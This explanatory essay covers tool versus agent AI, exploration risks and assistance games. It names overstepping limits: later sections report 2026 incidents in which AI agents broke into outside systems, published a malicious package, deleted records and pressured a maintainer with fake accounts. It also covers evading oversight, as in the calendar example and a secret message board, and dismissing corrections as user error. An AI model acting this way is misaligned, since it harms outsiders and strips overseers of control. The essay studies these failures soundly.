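People were arguing about whether a question-answering AI, or oracle, would be safe long before today's language models. In 2012, Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom warned that an oracle might gain its freedom through bribery, blackmail, pretended goodwill or answers with subtle side effects. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, objected that this treats an oracle as an agent trapped in a box. He argued, in a piece reposted in *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, that powerful AI could work like Google Maps, which scores possible routes, displays the best one and has no reason to trick the driver into taking it.

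Karnofsky described a "tool" as a system that calculates which action would best achieve something and then reports that action and the reasons for it, while an "agent" makes the same calculation and then carries out the action. Programmers can therefore build a tool by leaving out the instruction to act. A tool might need more data to make a good calculation, but Karnofsky thought it could explain what to collect and why. People could let it collect data by itself in areas where their reviews had stopped finding problems.

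Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose institute Karnofsky was criticising, answered in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* that reporting a plan is harder than it sounds. The full reason for a chess computer's move is a tree of billions of continuations, which nobody could read. The designers would therefore want plans that people can understand, so the program would have to choose explanations by their likely effect on the reader. Yudkowsky repeats a commenter's example of how this could go wrong, in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The program tells the patient that death is certain, and the patient commits suicide, which eliminates the disease at no cost.

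*What exactly is the difference between a “tool” and an “agent”* replies that a tool would choose its answer and its presentation separately, so it would not pick a presentation that makes the answer come true. This deals with the patient's case but not the bank's, where the answer is a bare number. Google Maps has the same problem. If it sends every driver down a quiet road because that road is five minutes faster, the road fills up and the forecast is wrong. Karnofsky is right that the program doesn't need to trick anyone, but its answers can still cause a traffic jam.

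In an earlier essay, *Dreams of Friendliness*, Yudkowsky asked whether an oracle would consider the consequences of answering. If it doesn't, it can't warn people about a dangerous answer, but if it does, the consequences affect which answers it gives. Scientist AI's designers accept this influence and leave the decision to the guardrail, which can withhold an answer but can't replace it with a more persuasive one.

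### Is a chess-move classifier an agent?

Suppose a program learns from a fixed collection of games to rate chess moves by quality. Someone then connects it to a mechanical arm that always plays the highest-rated move. The program now plays chess, though nothing inside it has changed. Some critics conclude that there is no sharp line between agents and non-agents, since almost any agent's actions could be relabelled as answers.

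If we rewire the arm to play the move with the second-highest rating, the classifier gives the same ratings as before and the arm plays worse. But if developers had trained the program through this arm and rewarded it for winning, it would have learned to give the best move the second-highest rating. Its answers would depend on what people do with them, which also makes a capable agent hard to control. Someone who decided to ignore its advice might find that the program had already adjusted the advice to account for this.

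The person using the classifier can therefore trust its ratings more, but the opponent still loses to the original arm just as often, whether or not the program "wants" to win. Similarly, a harmful plan that people follow exactly does the same damage whether it came from a tool or an agent. *Tools want to become agents* adds that the best plan may involve the AI itself. A tool asked how to run a factory cheaply might correctly recommend that its owners connect it to the machines.

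Agency also comes in degrees. Rewarding a system for a company's share price over several years would strongly favour outputs that influence events. Rewarding it for completing short coding tasks would favour them less, and training it to predict fixed records would favour them even less.

### Does a system need to act to be intelligent?

The essayist Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that agents will outperform tools even at answering questions. A system can learn more efficiently if it chooses its own data and how to use its computation. An agent can also refrain from acting when acting does not help, so Gwern expects it to do at least as well as a tool, provided it has enough data to learn when to refrain.

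"Action" covers a lot in this argument. Most of Gwern's examples are choices that a system makes without affecting anything outside its computer.

| What the system chooses | Example | Action on the outside world |
|---|---|---|
| How to compute an answer | Which parts of a picture to examine, and for how long | None |
| How to train | Which stored examples to study next | None |
| How to build a network | The number and type of layers | None |
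| Which new data to get | Which photographs an expert should label | Asking or searching |
| What to do | A laboratory experiment or a robot's movement | Direct |

A non-agentic predictor could have all the advantages in the first three rows, because consequence-invariant training still lets developers reward accuracy on stored data. People can provide much of the advantage in the fourth row by labelling the examples the system requests.

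Gwern's best-known example of outside action is also internal. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go, first learned to predict human players' moves. It then went from professional to superhuman strength by playing against itself, which let it explore positions that no human game contained. This self-play happened inside a computer, using rules that its designers already knew, so the example shows the value of trying things out but not of trying them on the outside world.

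The argument is stronger when nobody knows the rules. A robot arm moving at random will almost never grip an object, so a record of its movements contains few successes to learn from. An agent can try its best guess, see how it fails and improve it. Gwern also points out that human experts avoid the worst mistakes, so records of their work don't show what happens after such a mistake. People can run the missing tests, but they may not think of every situation that needs one.

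A system's internal choices may also be unsafe. Gwern notes that an intelligent tool would contain its own searches and planners, which might find dangerous strategies. Restricting the tool's access to the world would not remove this risk, because it arises inside the tool.

### Has competition favoured agents?

Gwern's other argument is economic. If a person's approval takes half the time of each decision, even an infinitely fast AI can only double the overall speed. The delay from human review matters more as the AI gets faster. If a task takes an AI nine hours and a reviewer one hour, removing the reviewer saves a tenth of the time. If a later AI needs only six minutes, removing the reviewer makes the work eleven times as fast.

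Reviewers may also stop improving the results. In "advanced chess", where people and computers play as teams, people at first improved results by choosing among the computer's suggestions. According to Gwern, from around 2007 games were increasingly decided by human errors, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

Karnofsky expected that people would mostly use powerful AI as a tool, since almost all software at the time could run that way. Yudkowsky replied that much software already acted without first getting a person's approval, including car stability controls, factory robots and high-frequency trading programs. Products from 2025 and 2026 support Yudkowsky's view, among them ChatGPT's deep research feature, coding agents and the automated laboratory that GPT-5 directed. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, argues that companies build agents because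 users want them and selling them makes business sense. Even Bengio plans to turn Scientist AI into an agent in response to this demand.

These products support the economic argument much better than the one about intelligence. Companies would have reason to sell agents even if a tool gave equally good answers, because many customers want the work done for them. The agents also rely on language models that acquired much of their knowledge by predicting text they did not select. A fair test of whether agents are more intelligent would compare them with a non-agentic predictor trained with similar data and computing power, but LawZero cannot yet afford to train one.

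## What can go wrong when an agent acts to find things out?

Much of the theory of reinforcement learning assumes that the environment is "ergodic", which means that an agent can get from any state to any other and so can recover from every mistake. A program learning chess can lose a million games and keep learning, because every new game starts with a full set of pieces. But a robot learning to walk beside a staircase may be too damaged to continue after its first fall.

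### Mistakes that nobody can undo

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, worked out what happens without that assumption. Their agent receives a reward between 0 and 1 at each step, and it can't rule out in advance any environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate. The agent is asymptotically optimal if, in every such environment, its expected future reward eventually approaches the best it could get from its current situation. This standard is modest, since a robot that has broken in a fall down the stairs can still meet it by doing as well as a broken robot can.

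Even so, the standard has an alarming consequence for any event that can be defined from the agent's actions and observations, such as the agent's destruction or a fire in its laboratory. With probability 1, either the event happens or the agent permanently loses any recognisable opportunity to cause it. When the event is the agent's destruction, Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome "incapacitation", because a real-world agent that could no longer destroy itself would have lost most of its other abilities too.

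The theorem's only assumption about the true environment is that no course of action brings near-maximal reward forever. For the proof, suppose the agent has pressed a red button nine times and never presses it again. Everything it has seen also fits a world in which the tenth press brings maximal reward forever. A computer could simulate that world, so an asymptotically optimal agent has to do well there too. But an agent that never presses the button again would always fall short of the maximum there. It must therefore press a tenth time and, by the same argument, an eleventh.

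The argument applies to any sequence of actions in any situation that recurs. If a sequence has a 1 in 1,000 chance of destroying the agent each time, the agent has a 37 percent chance of surviving 1,000 tries and about a 1 in 22,000 chance of surviving 10,000. The chance of survival approaches zero as the number of tries grows without limit.

Choosing experiments by expected information gain does not keep an agent from eventually trying everything. Cohen and colleagues show this for two of the best-known asymptotically optimal agents, both of which explore this way.

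The theorem doesn't establish how soon disaster comes, and nobody has to build an agent that meets the standard. An agent that maximises expected reward by Bayes' rule may stop exploring. In an example from the paper, restated here with money, one lever always pays 50 cents. A second lever pays a dollar or nothing. There is a 50 percent chance that it will never pay, a 25 percent chance that it pays from the start, and a 25 percent chance that it starts paying at some later round. The agent values each round's money 10 percent less than the previous round's. Trying the second lever at the start is worth the equivalent of 59 cents a round, so the agent should try it. If it tries again in round 100 and gets nothing, the chance that the lever will ever pay drops below 1 percent. Another try would be worth at most 46 cents a round, so the agent stops trying the second lever.

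Cohen and colleagues think it is reasonable for an agent to stop exploring when exploring is dangerous, even though it may miss a large reward. One of them wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough, but he never tried it. An asymptotically optimal agent would have had to jump. They propose an agent that lets a trusted mentor choose its exploratory actions.

### Curiosity about noise

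The simplest way to encourage exploration is to reward an agent for its prediction errors. An agent rewarded this way can keep watching television static forever, which researchers call the noisy-TV problem. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) distinguishes the case where the television is already on from the case where the agent holds the remote control and discovers that pressing a button produces endless surprises.

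*AIXIjs* (2017) shows how random noise can stop an agent from exploring. It simulates three agents in a small grid, where a tile next to the starting position emits random signals. Two of the agents sought observations to which their models assigned low probability, so they stopped exploring and watched the tile. The third sought expected information gain and ignored the tile, because random signals carry no information about how the grid works.

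Researchers can rarely calculate information gain exactly with neural networks, so they use substitutes. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) has the network predict its own error as well as the next observation, and rewards the agent only for error above the predicted amount. If the network predicts an error of 30 on TV static and the actual error is 30, the reward is zero. If it predicts an error of 5 in a strange room and the actual error is 30, the reward is 25. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* instead rewards learning progress, measured as the drop in error. If practice reduces the error in the room from 30 to 12, the reward is 18, while the static gives no reward because its error stays at 30.

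Both repairs take time to work, because the network first has to learn that the static is unpredictable. Rewarding learning progress can also lead an agent to abandon something difficult, such as a foreign language, which might look like noise until the agent's predictions begin to improve.

### Tampering with the source

Agents can also interfere with the source of their data. In 2011 Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau imagined a "delusion box", a device that lets an agent replace its sensory input with anything it likes. A reward-seeking agent would use the box to show itself the highest possible reward, and an agent that seeks accurate predictions would show itself a constant signal. A knowledge-seeking agent would learn nothing by faking its input this way. If it doesn't know which of four valves is leaking, looking at them provides 2 bits of information, but making the box display "valve 3"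 provides none, because the display would read the same whichever valve was leaking.

Ring and Orseau's knowledge-seeking agent was designed for worlds without randomness. In a random world it would watch the noisy tile. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) credits the version that maximises expected information gain to Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013). They reported that their agent avoids actions that lead into inescapable traps, because it could learn nothing more there. This protects it from traps that its model predicts, but not from dangers the model doesn't predict, such as an unfamiliar chemical that may explode.

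A knowledge-seeking agent does not deceive itself, but it may still damage other people's property. If an X-ray and a knife would both reveal what is in a parcel, an agent that scored its actions only by the information they gained would have no reason to prefer the X-ray.

Such an agent might also change the answer to a question instead of finding it. Suppose a bakery asks whether it will run out of flour by Friday, and the chances are even. Checking the stock might give an answer that is right 90 percent of the time, which provides 0.53 bits of information. Buying up all the flour makes the answer certain, which provides a full bit. Designers can remove this incentive by scoring only information about things the agent can't change, such as how much flour there was this morning.

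### Why agents with other goals want information

Most agents aren't rewarded for knowledge itself, but knowledge helps with nearly any goal. By Good's theorem, under the usual conditions, free information never lowers the expected value of a decision, and it raises that value whenever it might change the decision. This is one reason to expect capable agents to gather information nobody asked for.

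A mathematical result seems to support the expectation. An earlier theorem showed that if an agent performs almost optimally on a wide range of goals, anyone who questions it enough can approximately reconstruct a model of its environment from its choices. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends this result to agents that act partly at random and see only part of their surroundings. But like Richens and Everitt's theorem, this one doesn't establish how the agent got its knowledge, and the agent with two levers shows that even an ideal reasoner sometimes prefers not to find out.

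Safety researchers worry most about agents seeking information about the people in charge. Suppose an agent gets a reward of 6 for doing a job properly, 10 for a shortcut that nobody notices, and 0 for one that somebody does. A supervisor checks its work on half of all days, chosen at random. The shortcut's average reward is 5, so the agent works properly. If it could see the supervisor's calendar, it would take the shortcut on unchecked days and work properly on the others, for an average of 8. Reading the calendar would therefore raise its average reward by 2 and lead it to cheat on half of all days.

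The calendar is of no use to an agent that would never take the shortcut. So the argument that an agent will study its supervisors in order to evade them applies only to agents whose goals already conflict with their supervisors' and that have something to gain by acting unobserved, not to every capable agent. But a helpful agent also has reasons to learn about the people it works for, and its questions may look much like those of an agent that wants to evade them.

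In April 2026, the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) reported on a test of an open-source agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment. Despite initial countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was, and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. This shows that an agent can uncover such information, but not whether it would use that ability against anyone.

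### What a question gives away

An agent's questions also reveal information to whoever receives them. Suppose a firm is secretly considering buying one of eight companies, and its agent looks up the pension debts of one of them. The agent may learn little from the search, but someone who sees the query and knows the firm is looking to buy a company learns up to 3 bits, enough to identify the target.

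A probe can do more direct damage to whatever it touches. The surest way to find out how much traffic a hospital's booking system can handle is to increase the traffic until the system fails. A probe can also expose whoever sends it. Security companies run scanners that install newly published software to inspect it. In 2026, one installed a malicious package that Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, had published during a test. According to Anthropic (2026), the scanner leaked its login credentials, and the model used them to get into the security company's live database.

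### Searches that ended in break-ins

That was one of several incidents in 2026 in which agents entered outsiders' systems. In two that involved OpenAI, the agents broke in while looking for information.

On 18 June, an OpenAI research model got into a restricted statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Health Tech World's *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (2026) reports that the model was working on a health research task. Coker's *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026) adds that the model accessed both public and non-public files. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026) reports that OpenAI's review found no evidence that the model had accessed individual patients' records.

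The immediate cause of this breach was the agent's search for health data, some of which was in the portal. The agent did not limit itself to data it was allowed to read, and nothing in these reports suggests that it mistook the portal for a simulation. OpenAI noticed the breach only in mid-August, while reviewing old activity, and told the Australian government on 10 September. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026) reports that the company concluded it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner.

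In July, OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing the models' hacking skills in an isolated environment with some of the usual safeguards turned down. Paubox's *OpenAI says its AI agent drove Hugging Face breach* reports that the models found a way onto the internet and then identified Hugging Face as a possible source of information about the test. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) says that OpenAI did not know this was happening, and that the agents coordinated the attack through a secret message board.

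The agents sought information about the test because it would help them pass. The agents in ARIA's virtual worlds did something similar on a much smaller scale when they looked for logs of earlier attempts instead of doing the experiments.

### Discounting the evidence

The four incidents that Anthropic disclosed between July and September had a different cause. In each, a Claude model was doing a capture-the-flag exercise, in which it had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a piece of secret data. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a set-up error had left the connection open. None of the prompts specified which systems were in scope.

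| Model | What it did | How it treated signs that its target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious package that 15 outside systems installed | Never tested them systematically and usually explained them away |
| Internal research model | Broke into unrelated companies' systems | Ran tests, misread the results, and stopped after recognising a real company |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Downloaded a real company's user data and deleted records | Accepted that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise |
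| Early Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems when it couldn't abort its task | Anthropic had not yet investigated in depth |

Anthropic initially considered three of these incidents closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. It withdrew that judgement in September after more careful tests. Researchers separately showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each piece of computer output from the incident and asked whether it came from a real system. The copies answered yes for 79 percent of the outputs. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised signs that the system was real only three times, in about 1 percent of its actions.

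More evidence would not have solved the problem. The researchers replayed the moment just before Mythos 5 committed to publishing the package, and added signs that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 percent, but the share in which it acted outside its sandbox stayed at about 45 percent. At several points in the original run, the model had noted that its next step would work whether the environment was real or not. None of those steps was harmful in itself, but the attitude helps explain why the model never ran a proper test, since a test has no value to an agent that will do the same thing whatever the result.

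The internal research model investigated at length and concluded that it was inside a replica of the entire internet. When researchers replayed its deliberations, it reached the same conclusion 75 percent of the time. Opus 4.7 already knew that the company existed, so it needed no further evidence about reality. But it failed to check whether it had permission, and it attacked much less often in replays that contained clues that it lacked permission.

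Anthropic concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards continuing and that they pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no goals beyond those tasks and no attempt to hide what the models had done. It could not identify a single root cause in training, although adding more alignment exercises reduced biased reasoning on a separate test. It also believes that none of this would have happened if the environments had been cut off from the internet as intended.

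The models' behaviour could also change easily. A reminder to stay within scope stopped Mythos 5 in 90 percent of replays when the model had just read it, but in only 40 percent when the model had taken three more turns since. When the internal model was told that it could abandon a broken task without penalty, it did so every time within four turns of losing its original target.

### Replaying an attack

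Mythos 5 was also involved in an incident in July at UK AISI, which had deliberately switched internet access on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in nine of the model's 43 runs. In the worst run, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. No real-world harm resulted, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026).

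Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed this run with simulated tools. On long tasks, a model periodically replaces its history with a summary. The researchers edited that summary to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. With about four additions, Mythos 5 said more than half the time, when asked, that attacking would be harmful and out of scope. But even with 16 additions, it continued the attack in every replay. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 replays.

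This looks worse than Anthropic's finding that one plain statement in the output the model had just read always stopped it from publishing its package by the original route. The warning's position may explain part of the difference, as it did with the reminders about scope.

Järviniemi and colleagues also examined the reasons Mythos 5 gave for thinking that the maintainer was simulated. The project contained a file of instructions for AI coding assistants, and the model often inferred from this that the maintainer was an AI planted for the exercise. But human programmers who use such assistants keep the same kind of file. If the file were equally common among real and planted maintainers, finding it would not change the odds that this one was planted. The researchers listed 15 clearly invalid arguments of this sort, all favouring the conclusion that let the model carry on. They call this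 "motivated reasoning", though they warn that their evidence about its origin in training is indirect.

Researchers put eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises and recorded how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason given when it did not attack |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
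| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5's clean record is less reassuring than Opus 5.5's, because a more capable model with the same tendencies might have got past the obstacles. GPT-6 Astra's figure is also hard to interpret, because in 89 percent of its runs it wrote, correctly, that the results it was seeing were fabricated.

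Anthropic's newer models did far better than Mythos 5, but they also raised the possibility much more often that someone was testing their alignment. Mythos 5 did so in only 2 percent of its runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell whether the newer models have become less willing to attack outsiders or better at recognizing when researchers are watching.

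## When does asking people make an agent safer?

Suppose someone tells an agent to free up disk space, and the agent finds a folder of old photographs. If its only goal is free space, it will delete them. If its goal is to do what the user wants, and it is unsure what that is, it has a reason to ask first and accept the answer. This is the main safety argument for coupling perception with action, since asking is an action that lets an agent find out what people want before it does something they would regret.

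An assistance game is a mathematical model of this situation. A person and a robot share the goal of satisfying the person's preferences, but only the person knows what they are, so the robot has to learn about them from what the person says and does. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses a very small game of this kind to study whether a robot would let a person switch it off.

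The robot can take an action at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the person either allows the action or switches the robot off. Suppose the robot estimates a 60 percent chance that the action is worth +10 to the person and a 40 percent chance that it is worth −12.

| Robot's choice | Action is good (60%) | Action is bad (40%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 10 | −12 | 1.2 |
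| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Propose the action and wait | 10 | 0 | 6 |

Waiting is worth 4.8 more than acting, because a person who knows what she wants will stop the robot whenever the action is bad. This gain is the value of the information in her decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot never loses by waiting for such a person, and that it always gains if it is unsure whether the action is good or bad.

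The robot gains only because the person's decision depends on what the action is worth to her. If lightning switched the robot off 40 percent of the time, regardless of the action's value, waiting would be worth 0.6 × 1.2 = 0.72, which is less than acting immediately. A robot that saw its user as a random hazard would therefore prefer to disable the switch.

### When the robot is sure or the person makes mistakes

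The robot gains less from asking as it becomes more confident. The last column below shows how often the person could answer wrongly, for good and bad actions alike, before asking became worse than acting.

| Chance that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of asking someone who knows | Gain from asking | Highest useful error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.2 | 6 | 4.8 | 44% |
| 90% | 7.8 | 9 | 1.2 | 12% |
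| 99% | 9.78 | 9.9 | 0.12 | 1.2% |

A robot that is completely certain gains nothing by asking, and it does worse if the person ever makes a mistake. Sometimes a robot is right not to ask. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not give the child an off switch. The car has little doubt about what it should do, and the child can't judge its driving.

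Real people probably make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. To represent this, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues set the probability that the person allows an action worth U to

1 / (1 + e^(−U/β))

where a higher β means a less reliable person. If β is 5, the person in the example allows the good action 88 percent of the time and the bad one 8 percent of the time. Asking is then worth 4.9, which is still far better than acting at once.

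Keeping a robot permanently unsure so that it always asks makes it less useful, because a robot with no information about someone's tastes can't tell which of a hundred restaurants to suggest. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most useful when it was exactly as uncertain as the evidence warranted. Making it more uncertain reduced its usefulness more when it had more actions to choose from.

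People also need a way to express what they want. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) proves that in some games, no learning method can avoid losses that grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Suppose a person has one of three wishes in each round but only two buttons to signal it. Any fixed code leaves out one wish. With hindsight, the person and the robot could have picked a code that worked in at least two-thirds of the rounds. But if each new wish is chosen to be as likely as possible to defeat their current code, they succeed at most half the time, so they fall short by at least one round in six, however long they practise. Real wishes are unlikely to change this way, but the result is still a reason to let people answer in their own words.

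### Would a fully informed agent still defer?

Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes a dispute over this approach. Stuart Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley favours it, while Eliezer Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues that it won't work. The institute objects that uncertainty gives an agent a reason to learn what people want, but no lasting reason to obey them, so the agent will stop deferring once it has learned all it can. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge a related limitation of their game, in which the person's decision is the robot's only source of information. A robot with other sources might disable the switch, use those sources to learn what the person wants, and then decide for itself.

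This does little harm if the agent has learned the right preferences. The danger is that it never considered the true preferences as a possibility, just as one system left the XOR rule out of its list. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour and is unsure only about the colour. It might ask many sincere questions about colours without ever asking whether anyone wants paperclips.

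An agent in this position can also dismiss a correction as a probable mistake. Suppose it is 99.9 percent sure that an action is good and believes that its user gives the wrong answer 5 percent of the time. If the user tells it to stop, the odds that the action is good fall by Bayes' rule from 999 to 1 to about 53 to 1, so the agent is still 98 percent sure. It therefore expects that going ahead will serve the user better than stopping.

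Defenders reply that the fault here lies in the list of possible preferences, and that a bad list would spoil any method of learning what people want. That is true, but critics want an off switch precisely because they expect such faults. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say a robot also has reason to defer because the person may know something it doesn't. A robot that knew its user's preferences perfectly might still not know that a bridge had closed. This reason is weaker if the robot thinks it is better informed than the user.

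A third response is to stop relying on uncertainty. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi gives an agent five objectives: to defer to people, to preserve their access to the off switch, to tell the truth, to limit its side effects, and to do its task. The weights on these objectives are so far apart that no amount of success at the task can make up for a failure to defer. Nayebi proves that such an agent accepts correction in a version of the off-switch game where it sees only part of the situation. The agent would defer even when it is certain. But the proof applies to an agent that already has these objectives, and doesn't show how developers could train a real system to have them.

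I find the objection convincing against uncertainty as the only safeguard.

It is weaker while an agent still has a lot to learn about the people it works for, because asking is most useful then.

### Asking a mentor how to avoid disaster

Asking questions can also help an agent that knows its goal but not which actions are irreversible. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a choice between two actions, where one leads to high reward forever, the other leads to low reward forever, and the agent has no information about which is which. No learning method can solve this problem alone, but the agent can solve it by asking a mentor who knows the answer.

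Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, designed an agent that sometimes lets a mentor act for it. The agent lists the most probable descriptions of its world until they cover, say, 95 percent of its posterior. It picks the plan whose worst-case value across those descriptions is highest. It lets the mentor act if that worst-case value is zero, or if it estimates, using a random draw from its beliefs, that the mentor would do better by more than a random margin. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor, and that its chance of asking for help approaches zero.

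The safety proof reverses the argument about the red button, in which an agent had to keep pressing because the next press might bring endless reward. Suppose nobody has ever mixed two chemicals. Everything the agent has seen is consistent with a world in which mixing them brings zero reward forever. A sufficiently pessimistic agent still considers that world possible, so it probably never mixes them unless the mentor has done so first. This holds even if the designers don't know that the mixture is dangerous.

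The required pessimism can be extreme. If β is the share of the posterior that the list covers, the chance that the agent causes a given unprecedented event is at most

(1 − β) / (c × w)

Here w is the initial probability of the true world, and c is the probability of the world with the disaster divided by that of the true world. If w and c were both 1 in 100, β would have to be 99.9999 percent to guarantee a risk below 1 percent. The proof also assumes that the true world is among those the agent considers and that real rewards never fall below some positive minimum. The calculations are intractable in any realistic setting, and the performance results don't establish how long the agent takes to catch up with its mentor.

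*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) gives a simpler design that does have such rates. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent believes that a reward of −L is possible. If L is 999, a 0.2 percent chance of getting −L forever is enough to lower its expected reward to −1, and a mentor then takes over. The agent also hands control to its mentors at random times to learn from them. Ignoring constant and logarithmic factors, these random handovers take up about 10,000 of the first million steps.

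If L is large enough, the agent never causes a given event before a mentor does. But L has to double for each extra bit in the shortest program that can recognise the event, so an event whose program is 20 bits longer needs an L about a million times larger. The ideal agent is also impossible to compute exactly. It avoids harmless novelty as well as dangerous novelty, so it can't reach a result that requires doing something its mentors could never do. Ebtekar and Cohen add that it might build a successor that lacks this restraint and that a mentor might be unable to stop.

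In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) avoid reasoning about every possible world by assuming that what is safe in one situation is probably safe in a similar one. For example, a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray usually call for the same treatment. They prove that, under this assumption, an agent that asks its mentor for help in a shrinking share of rounds is still almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor never would.

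They therefore also assume that the mentor follows a policy simple enough for standard methods to learn. Their agent predicts the mentor's action and takes it if the mentor has chosen the same action in a similar situation. Otherwise it asks the mentor. Learning keeps the number of mistakes low, and asking in unfamiliar situations limits how bad each mistake can be. The share of rounds in which the agent asks and its total extra risk compared with the mentor both approach zero as the planned number of rounds grows.

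The 2025 paper extends this from avoiding catastrophe to earning high reward. It compares the agent with a mentor who starts from the same place, so if a robot breaks itself on the first day, its later failures still count against it. The drawback is the number of questions, which grows roughly as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where T is the number of rounds and n is the number of features that describe a situation. Over a million rounds, ignoring constant factors, that is about 32,000 questions with one feature and 530,000 with ten. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm is not ready for practical use. It also needs a perfect way to measure how similar two situations are, and an agent that mistakes a strange situation for a familiar one won't ask for help.

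A mentor may be expensive or unavailable. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025) studies an agent that can decline to act instead of asking for help. The agent can learn safely if enough of what it encounters is close to what it already knows. If everything it encounters is very unfamiliar, it has no safe way to explore.

### Do deployed agents ask when they should?

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined about 500,000 interactive sessions from ordinary use of its coding agent, Claude Code. As tasks became more complex, the agent stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones.

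Anthropic also used Claude to sort the reasons for stopping. The most common reasons were these.

| Why Claude Code stopped | Share | Why users interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To let the user choose between approaches | 35% | To correct the agent or supply technical details it lacked | 32% |
| To collect test results or other diagnostic data | 21% | The agent was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
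| To ask what a vague or partial request meant | 13% | They could manage the rest without help | 7% |
| To ask for login details or access it lacked | 12% | They preferred to do the next step, such as testing, by hand | 7% |
| To have an action approved first | 11% | The requirements had changed | 5% |

About 59 percent of the stops were about what the user wanted or would allow, and another 33 percent were about missing facts or access. Users most often interrupted the agent to give it context, which suggests that it may also have missed some useful questions.

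These figures show that the agent asks questions, but counting questions can't distinguish an agent that asks at the right times from one that asks at random. Anthropic warns that some questions may be unnecessary and that product features may affect how often the agent stops. A better test would use pairs of coding tasks that differ only in whether the request leaves out an essential detail. A good agent would ask about the incomplete request and carry out the complete one without asking.

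The data also come mostly from software work in late 2025 and early 2026, and they are weak evidence about rare, dangerous cases. In one of the break-ins that Anthropic disclosed later in 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company but did not check whether it had permission to attack. An agent that regularly asks sensible questions about software design can still fail to ask a critical one, such as whether it has permission to act.

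### What questions cost

Every question takes time. If the delay lowers the user's payoff by 0.5 on the scale of the off-switch example, a robot that is 60 percent sure should still ask, because asking gains it 4.8, but one that is 99 percent sure should not, because asking gains it only 0.12. The loss from delay is larger if the user has gone to lunch and the agent waits an hour for a reply.

Frequent questions can also make the answers worse. If a tired user in the example approves half of the bad actions, the value of asking falls from 6 to 3.6. If she approves everything, it falls to 1.2, the same as acting without asking, and the delay lowers it further. Anthropic argues that requiring people to approve every action would create friction without necessarily making agents safer.

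One way to save people's attention is to let software handle routine cases. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, has a mode where a classifier reviews an agent's actions. When the classifier blocks an action, it explains why, and the agent can often find a safer way to continue without involving the user. Cursor reports that about 7 percent of chats in this mode interrupt the user at least once, compared with about 40 percent of actions previously blocked for some business customers. These figures aren't directly comparable because one counts chats and the other counts actions. A low interruption rate also doesn't show that the classifier referred the right cases to the user.

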